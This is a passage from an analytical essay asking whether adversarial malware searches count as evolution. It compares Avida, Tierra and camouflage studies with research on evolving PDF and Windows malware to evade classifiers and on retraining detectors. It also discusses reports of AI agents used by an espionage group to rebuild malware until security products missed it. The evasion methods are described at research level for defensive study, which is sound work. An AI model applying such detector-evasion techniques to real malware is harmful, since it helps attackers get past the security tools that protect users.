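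The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under each, so no single simpler function or pair of them was necessary. But when none of the simpler functions was rewarded, EQU never appeared. These populations even had a slight advantage. Their programs were shorter and reproduced faster, so they tried an average of 21.5 million genotypes, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded.

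The difference between 23 successes and none is far too large to be due to chance, but 50 failures do not prove that EQU cannot evolve without rewards for simpler functions. If each such population had a 6% chance of evolving it, all 50 would still fail about one time in 20.

The researchers also saw how the simpler functions helped. In the population they studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. However, the mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

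An oracle like the one in the PDF experiment would have stopped this process at the beginning. It would have compared each program's output with that of the ancestor, which performed no logical functions, and rejected the first program to perform one. An oracle that accepted new functions but rejected any program that lost one would also have hindered the process, because in 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that completed EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function.

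Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that removing the rewards confirmed this. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that selection can build complex functions, but it does not show that a given environment will happen to reward the right steps, because the experimenters chose the rewards.

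The researchers did not choose the solutions, though. The programs used at least 17 to 43 instructions for EQU, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories from the field, describes each solution as unpredictably different. The programs' ancestors could not perform EQU, although the researchers had put it on the list. The Bagle search also had a list, but its library contained the finished parts, whereas Avida's programs had to build EQU from instructions that could not perform it individually.

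### Parasites in place of higher rewards

Later work in Avida shows that the rewards need not rise with difficulty. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, let programs sustain themselves by performing any of the nine functions, with no extra reward for harder ones. Half of the populations also contained parasites, programs that could infect a host only if they performed at least one of the same functions as the host. A parasite took 80% of its host's processing time.

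EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Programs in both groups could survive by performing any of the simpler functions, so having a viable program at every step towards EQU was not enough. The harder functions also had to offer an advantage, and the parasites created one by making the easier functions dangerous. Individual parasites often evolved to perform four or five functions, so a host that returned to an old function was likely to meet a parasite that could still use it.

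The hosts also became more evolvable. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in populations that had evolved with parasites. Zaman and colleagues suggest that lineages able to switch quickly were more likely to survive, although selection never acted on that ability directly.

### New ways of life in Tierra

Thomas Ray's Tierra had no list of rewarded functions. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes a block of computer memory in which programs took turns using the processor. When the memory filled up, the system generally deleted the oldest programs first, but it deleted programs that made many errors sooner. A program left more descendants if it copied itself faster or avoided deletion for longer.

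The 80-instruction ancestor in Tierra measured its length by finding markers at its beginning and end. A single flipped bit could turn a marker near the middle into a copy of the end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced an offspring of that size, which lacked the copying procedure. The offspring could not reproduce on its own, but programs in Tierra could run their neighbours' code, so it became a parasite that used a neighbour's copying procedure.

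Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In some runs Ray then found hosts that resisted them, parasites that got around the resistance, and "hyper-parasites", which took over a parasite's processing time and used it to copy themselves. Parasitism would arguably be transformational on Taylor's scale, since it can't be described in terms of independent self-copying programs.

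A single mutation was enough to produce the first parasite, mainly by leaving code out. The parasite needed no intermediate steps because a neighboring program already had the missing function, whereas Lenski and colleagues found that EQU evolved gradually. Useful intermediate steps therefore seem necessary mainly for complex functions that a program has to build for itself. In the malware searches, variants did not share an environment, so they could not exploit one another in this way.

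Ray wrote no fitness function, but he designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutation. By his estimate, Redcode has about 100 billion distinct instructions, counting the numbers attached to them, while Tierra's language has 32. Tierra's programs find code by searching for a matching pattern instead of giving a numerical address, an idea Ray took from how molecules recognise one another by shape. He also prevented programs from writing to each other's memory but let them use the code in it, and the parasites could not have lived without that access.

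Ray thought the simulations of his day were limited by their "pre-defined genes, alleles, and fitness functions", and he called them "dead ended". His description predates the Bagle study by 18 years but fits it closely. It fits the PDF search less well, because a document could gain or lose objects freely, although the fitness function was also fixed.

### The camouflage reply

A defender of the malware experiments can reply that adaptation does not require a new function. Camouflage changes only how an animal looks, yet biologists count it among the clearest cases of adaptation. *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* (Walton and Stevens, 2018) tested the camouflage of the peppered moth, the textbook example. In unpolluted woodland, pale artificial moths survived 21% better than dark ones because, to birds' eyes, they matched the lichen more closely.

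The closest animal counterpart to the PDF search is an experiment in which wild birds took the place of the classifier. In *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns*, Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko (2024) printed patterns on small shells, hid food under them and set them out on trays of gravel, four to a tray. Carrion crows were the main predators in one run and a robin in the other. To make each new generation, a genetic algorithm recombined and mutated the patterns from the two shells that the birds attacked last in each tray. The birds encountered 1,296 shells over 11 generations in one run and 16 in the other. The patterns came to resemble the gravel more closely by several measures, though the effects were fairly small. In *CamoEvo* (Hancock and Troscianko, 2022), an earlier version for computer screens, patterns became significantly harder to detect within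 10 to 30 generations.

In the bird experiment, as in the PDF search, the experimenters made every copy, supplied the mutations and ranked the results by a detector's responses. They needed no oracle to check that each variant still worked, because a new pattern could not spoil the food. If the shells adapted to the birds, it is hard to deny that the PDF files adapted to the classifier, at least where the changes built up over many steps.

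In animals, the best appearance depends on behaviour. *Camouflage predicts survival in ground-nesting birds* (Troscianko, Wilson-Aggarwal and colleagues, 2016) found that plover and courser eggs were more likely to survive if their contrast matched the surroundings. These birds flee when a threat approaches. Nightjars stay motionless on the nest, and the survival of their eggs depended on how well the parent's plumage matched. Animals can evolve a new appearance and a new behaviour together, but in the malware searches, the oracle ruled this out by holding behaviour fixed.

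The reply does not show that changes in appearance can keep producing new abilities. Once a moth matches the bark perfectly, further changes in colour cannot help it until the bark or the birds change. But new functions can also run out. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, programs on the winning line performed all nine rewarded functions from the 306th of its 344 steps onwards, so no further function could earn a reward.

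Taylor points out that a population stops at the peak set by a fixed definition of fitness, and this applies to both appearance and function. Iliopoulos and colleagues may therefore have overstated the role of function in open-ended evolution and understated that of a changing environment. Letting functions evolve freely has not solved the problem, since *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) reports that researchers still find it difficult to build models in which open-ended evolution continues. In Zaman and colleagues' experiments, hosts evolved more complex functions with a fixed mix of parasites than with none, and the most complex functions when the parasites could evolve in response.

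## Detectors that respond, and evidence from outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments, the classifier did not change during the search, so any weakness remained and the search could keep trying until a variant got through. If the operator retrains the classifier on the variants that got through, it may start to detect them. The search may then find new variants that evade it, prompting more retraining, and the two may go on adapting to each other. Or the search may fail because no combination of the permitted changes can get a file past the retrained classifier.

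The bit-string toy shows both possibilities. Of the 32 strings that begin with 101, 16 pass the original detector. If the operator responds by memorising each string that gets through, the search runs out of solutions after 16 rounds. With 20 scored bits and a limit of nine ones, about 430,000 strings pass. That is too many to memorise one at a time, so the detector has to generalise from a few examples.

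The two sides can also repeat the same moves indefinitely. Suppose the operator reacts to strings full of zeros by flagging zeros instead of ones. The search turns the zeros back into ones, the operator switches back, and neither side gains anything. Applying both rules at once would end the cycle, but it would flag every string, including harmless ones, because any five bits include at least three ones or at least three zeros. A test of a retrained detector therefore has to include ordinary files as well as evolved ones.

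### Retraining the PDF classifiers

Retraining raised the accuracy of MDEA's detector by three percentage points. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues achieved much larger gains against the PDF search designed by Xu and colleagues. They ran the search on 40 seeds, added the resulting files to the training data, retrained the classifier and ran the search again. They then measured the classifier's robustness on 100 other seeds, as the share for which the search found no evasive variant.

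They used two versions of Hidost. The early one, which Xu and colleagues attacked, has 6,087 features. The later one merges routes that mean the same thing and has 961 features. They also used two versions of PDFrate with the same 135 features. One used the measured values, such as the number of objects of a given kind, and the other recorded only whether each value was zero.

| Classifier | Robustness before retraining | Robustness after retraining on evolved files |
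|---|---|---|
| Hidost, early version | 16% | 96% |
| Hidost, later version | 2% | 98% |
| PDFrate, measured values | 2% | 96% |
| PDFrate, zero or not | 100% | no retraining needed |

The early Hidost took ten rounds of retraining, and the search showed clear signs of failing only after the sixth. Giving the search more generations against the final classifier barely helped. Retraining left accuracy on ordinary files almost unchanged, so the classifier had not become robust by flagging everything.

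The 16% in the first row also corrects the original experiment, in which the search defeated this classifier, Hidost, for all 500 seeds. Tong and colleagues found that an error in the search software had given the classifier the wrong feature values. With the error fixed, the search still succeeded with 84 of the 100 test seeds, so Hidost was weak, but less weak than the original result suggested.

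### Features that the harm requires

Running the full search in every round is slow because of the sandbox. A common shortcut is to alter the list of feature values directly, without producing a matching document. The changes lower the score while keeping the total change small, and the classifier is then retrained on the altered lists. This shortcut raised robustness to only 62% for the early Hidost and 70% for the later one. Some of the altered lists described files that could not have worked, so the classifiers were partly training against attacks nobody could carry out.

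Tong and colleagues improved the shortcut by identifying conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without destroying the malicious behaviour. In the toy, these are the three opening bits. In a PDF whose attack depends on an embedded script, they include the parts of the tree that hold the script and allow it to run. An automated procedure found eight conserved features for the early Hidost, seven for the later one and four for the zero-or-not version of PDFrate. When the researchers repeated the shortcut with these features fixed, robustness rose to 87% for the early Hidost and 100% for the later one.

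Xu and colleagues had recommended relying on conserved features. A classifier that used only the eight conserved features of the early Hidost resisted the search completely, but it did poorly on ordinary files. At a setting that raised false alarms on 4% of benign files, it missed 11% of the malicious ones. The parts an attack needs are often parts that harmless documents need too. In the toy example, a detector that flags every string beginning with 101 is ideal only if no harmless string begins that way.

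Ordinary training is also poor at finding conserved features. Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick the eight features most useful for separating malicious from benign files, and only three were conserved. The method selects features that differ between existing malicious and benign files, whether or not the attack needs them.

### Whether the detectors were merely weak

The two versions of PDFrate give some of the best evidence for the detector reading. With the same seeds and permitted changes, the search beat one version almost every time and the other never, so the files' capacity to change did not decide the outcome. The result surprised Tong and colleagues. One likely reason for it is that a search can shift a count a little at a time, while a feature that records only whether the count is zero changes only when the first such object is added or the last one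 is removed.

Retraining the classifier with the same features stopped the same search for nearly every seed. This fits the detector reading less well, since that reading predicts that evasion will continue as long as the features stay shallow. Xu and colleagues had also doubted that more training data would be enough. The features contained enough information to recognise the evolved files, but the classifier had not learned to use it because it could classify the original training data without it.

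But that success was narrow. Tong and colleagues tried other attacks on the classifiers that resisted the evolutionary search. One used a neural network to choose features to add, and in most cases it reduced robustness to 0%. Another placed malicious content inside benign documents and also defeated most of the classifiers. The classifiers had learned to recognise the products of one search. This supports the search reading, since evasion resumed once designers supplied different changes.

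Classifiers trained with the conserved features held fixed did much better. They resisted the neural network every time, although that test altered feature lists without building documents. The researchers also wrote an attack that made the software overlook the conserved features by exploiting a fault in how it read PDFrate's features. Against this attack, a classifier that used only the conserved features had a robustness of 0%, while one trained on all the features, with the conserved ones held fixed, kept 98%. A feature is therefore conserved only as far as the software measures it correctly, since the harmful part can still be in the file when the detector no longer registers it.

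### Attacker and detector in alternating rounds

In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure on Windows programs. Their attacker used a bandit method, which tries different kinds of change and gradually favours those that have worked best. Once a file got past the detector, the attacker removed any changes that were unnecessary. Unlike a genetic algorithm, this method has no population of variants that compete to leave offspring.

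The researchers tested three malware families separately, with 250 malicious and 250 benign samples for each. They compared a detector that was never retrained, one retrained once on the attacker's files, and one retrained repeatedly until the attacker found almost nothing new.

| Malware family | Evasion, no retraining | Evasion, one retraining | Evasion, repeated retraining | New evasive files in each round |
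|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| DCRat | 96% | 90% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |

The paper's summary contrasts evasion rates as high as 90% with rates of 0% to 1.89%. The 90% rate is for DCRat after one retraining of its detector. Before any retraining, the evasion rates for DCRat and Mokes were even higher. Retraining once can thus leave a detector almost as exposed as before, so a study that stops there may show little about what a defender who keeps retraining could achieve.

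The samples were small. The percentages for Strab are consistent with a test set of 53 malicious files, in which case 1.89% would be a single file. Jurečková and colleagues report that the average number of queries per successful evasion rose from 31 to 3,118 for this family, and 3,118 would then be the count for that one file. They chose the three families because the attacker had done well on them before, which made the initial evasion rates high. They relied on changes meant to preserve behaviour and report no sandbox test of the altered files.

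The numbers of new files the attacker found in each round come closest to showing coevolution. For Strab, the number fell to 25 and then rose to 99, so the attacker had apparently found a new way to evade the detector after an old one was blocked. In the next round it found only one file. For DCRat, the attacker succeeded just as often after the detector had been retrained twice as before, then failed completely.

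The detector kept every evasive file from earlier rounds in its training data, but the attacker started each round from the original malware. Tong and colleagues' search also restarted from its seeds. A population of programs that had been through three rounds would carry the changes that had worked in each. These experiments removed that inheritance, so they test whether a detector can exhaust a fixed set of changes, not whether a lineage of files can keep adapting.

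Jurečková and colleagues describe the end point as a practical equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy. That may be true for this attacker and this set of changes, but they did not test the hardened detectors against a different attacker, and Tong and colleagues' results suggest that such an attacker could do much better.

### Selection by survival

Luo objected that experimenters had always calculated fitness themselves, and built a laboratory where the outcome depends on whether the malware survives a defender. The laboratory consists of eight identical virtual machines on an isolated network. Luo wrote an adaptive malicious program and a generator that produces variants of it from a list of settings. The defender has two parts: a monitoring program that looks for unusual behaviour, and a "hunter" that patrols the machines at intervals and shuts down whatever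 it identifies as the intruder. Luo recorded how long each variant lasted and how many of its assigned tasks it finished.

The defence varied in strength. Under conventional defences based on lists of known signs, 12 combinations of variant and defence level produced no alerts and no losses. When the hunter was active, all nine variants died in every run. In both cases the variants all fared alike, so selection could not favour any of them. The same happens with the toy's self-copying strings when every detector has the same threshold.

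Luo's conclusion that blacklisting creates no selection pressure goes beyond the evidence, because the lists in this test matched none of the variants. A list that matched some variants and missed others would affect which ones survived, and so would create selection pressure.

Luo then adjusted the pressure so that some variants might survive. In the latest generation, eight variants each went through three ten-minute rounds. One survived all three, completing its tasks and escaping every patrol. Another survived two, and the other six died in every round. The variants probably differed in their ability to survive, because if survival were pure luck, all five survivals in the 24 runs would fall within only two variants about once in 250 times. The successful variant's 100% survival rate is less certain, since a variant with an even chance in each round would survive all three one time in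 eight. Each round also included only one full sweep of the machine, and Luo leaves open whether the successful variant would survive several.

The surviving variant combined two kinds of difference that Luo's analysis of the detector had identified as likely ways to evade it. Luo considers this the strongest result, because "blind selection" found what theory had predicted. But the experiment seems closer to a well-planned comparison of prepared alternatives than to a population evolving unguided. The eight variants included an unaltered control, several with one or two settings changed, and one that combined the changes. Luo had also allowed the relevant settings to vary after an earlier round showed that they were holding the program back.

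Luo had revised the defence in similar ways before, building a detector around one of the program's behaviours, then changing that behaviour, then mapping where the detector failed. Each side changed in response to the other, which meets the usual definition of coevolution, but Luo made the changes on both sides. This experiment is better described as selection by the environment than the PDF search is, because no classifier score ranked the variants. The experimenter still supplied the variation and copying, and set the strength of the defence.

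### Malware that AI agents rebuilt after detection

In September 2026 several news stories, including CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, described malware that an AI system rewrote whenever a security product detected it. The primary source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's AI model, Claude, that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case concerns an espionage group whose activity matches public descriptions of a Russian state-linked actor. The group used AI agents, programs in which a model carries out many steps with little supervision, to check whether security products recognised its malware. If so, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it, and the group then used it in real operations.

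This loop closely resembles the laboratory searches. It starts with a working program, changes it, tests each version against a detector and keeps those that pass. Although security products did the testing, the people who designed the workflow did the selecting, so in Boudry's terms this is breeding. They made an undetected version the goal and decided that detected ones should go back for more work. They also chose the targets and revised the agents' instructions when needed.

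The changes were less like mutations than those in the PDF search. A language model that edits a program in response to a detection is working on a stated problem, as a programmer would. Spafford refused to call it evolution when programmers revised viruses to get past antivirus software, and by that standard the new case differs mainly in who does the programming. This case gives little evidence about how often ordinary software survives random change. It makes the search reading more important in practice, because a designer who can give agents both the editing and the testing no longer needs software that tolerates random mutation.

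The agents also worked outside the program they were changing, so when a version was detected, the group lost only that version. It still had the means to produce another, and it knew that the detected one had failed.

Anthropic argues that such a loop could undo the setback that a new detection normally causes attackers, and that attackers could, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders produce them. Anthropic doesn't report how many rebuilds there were, how long either side took, or how the agents checked that a rebuilt program still worked. The account therefore shows that someone used the loop, but not how well it performed against defenders who were also updating their products. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones.

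Malware can vary without such feedback. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a Google report of a program that prompted an AI model to rewrite its code every hour, whether or not it had been detected. Scheduled rewrites like these produce variation but don't, on their own, provide selection.

### Twelve files out of 405

A month before Anthropic's report, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much calmer assessment, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). The team collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and looked for them in records from the company's customers' computers. Only 12 appeared there, and the company's products detected all of them. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that organisations used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached.

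The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem because they cover different things. Unit 42 counted files and checked how many had reached its customers, while Anthropic described an operation. The computer records also ended in June 2025, before any of the activity in Anthropic's account began.

Another limit, important for evolving malware, is that the team identified each sample by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so a search for 405 fixed hashes will miss any altered descendant of those files, even one that behaves identically. The search can show that particular samples did not spread among these customers, but their variants may have spread undetected.

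Seven of the 12 files were versions of one ransomware program, all built within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 sees that pace as a sign that a language model helped. It may be, but a programmer working alone could also build seven versions in that time. Either way, it looks like a developer was revising the program, rather than the program varying by itself.

Unit 42 found more broadly that AI had changed how people wrote the malware but not how it behaved when it ran, so detectors that watch behaviour caught it as usual. This agrees with Iliopoulos and colleagues' argument about defences that respond to behaviour. The finding also suggests why a loop that rebuilds files until they look new might work well against one product and poorly against another.

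The security company Arctic Wolf, however, found that signature-based antivirus products missed 39% of the samples in its collection of AI-assisted malware when it obtained them. Signatures describe known files, so newly written malware will often escape detection even if it hasn't adapted to anything. Only 1.4% of the samples had a link to known targeted attacks or known attackers, which fits Unit 42's impression that most such files see little use.

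Later in August, Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power from defenders to attackers*, reported the same team's warning that attacks using AI agents had begun and that organisations were unprepared for what would follow. In November the team described real campaigns of this kind in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), reporting that the attackers' agents automated break-ins across several kinds of system but used standard tools.
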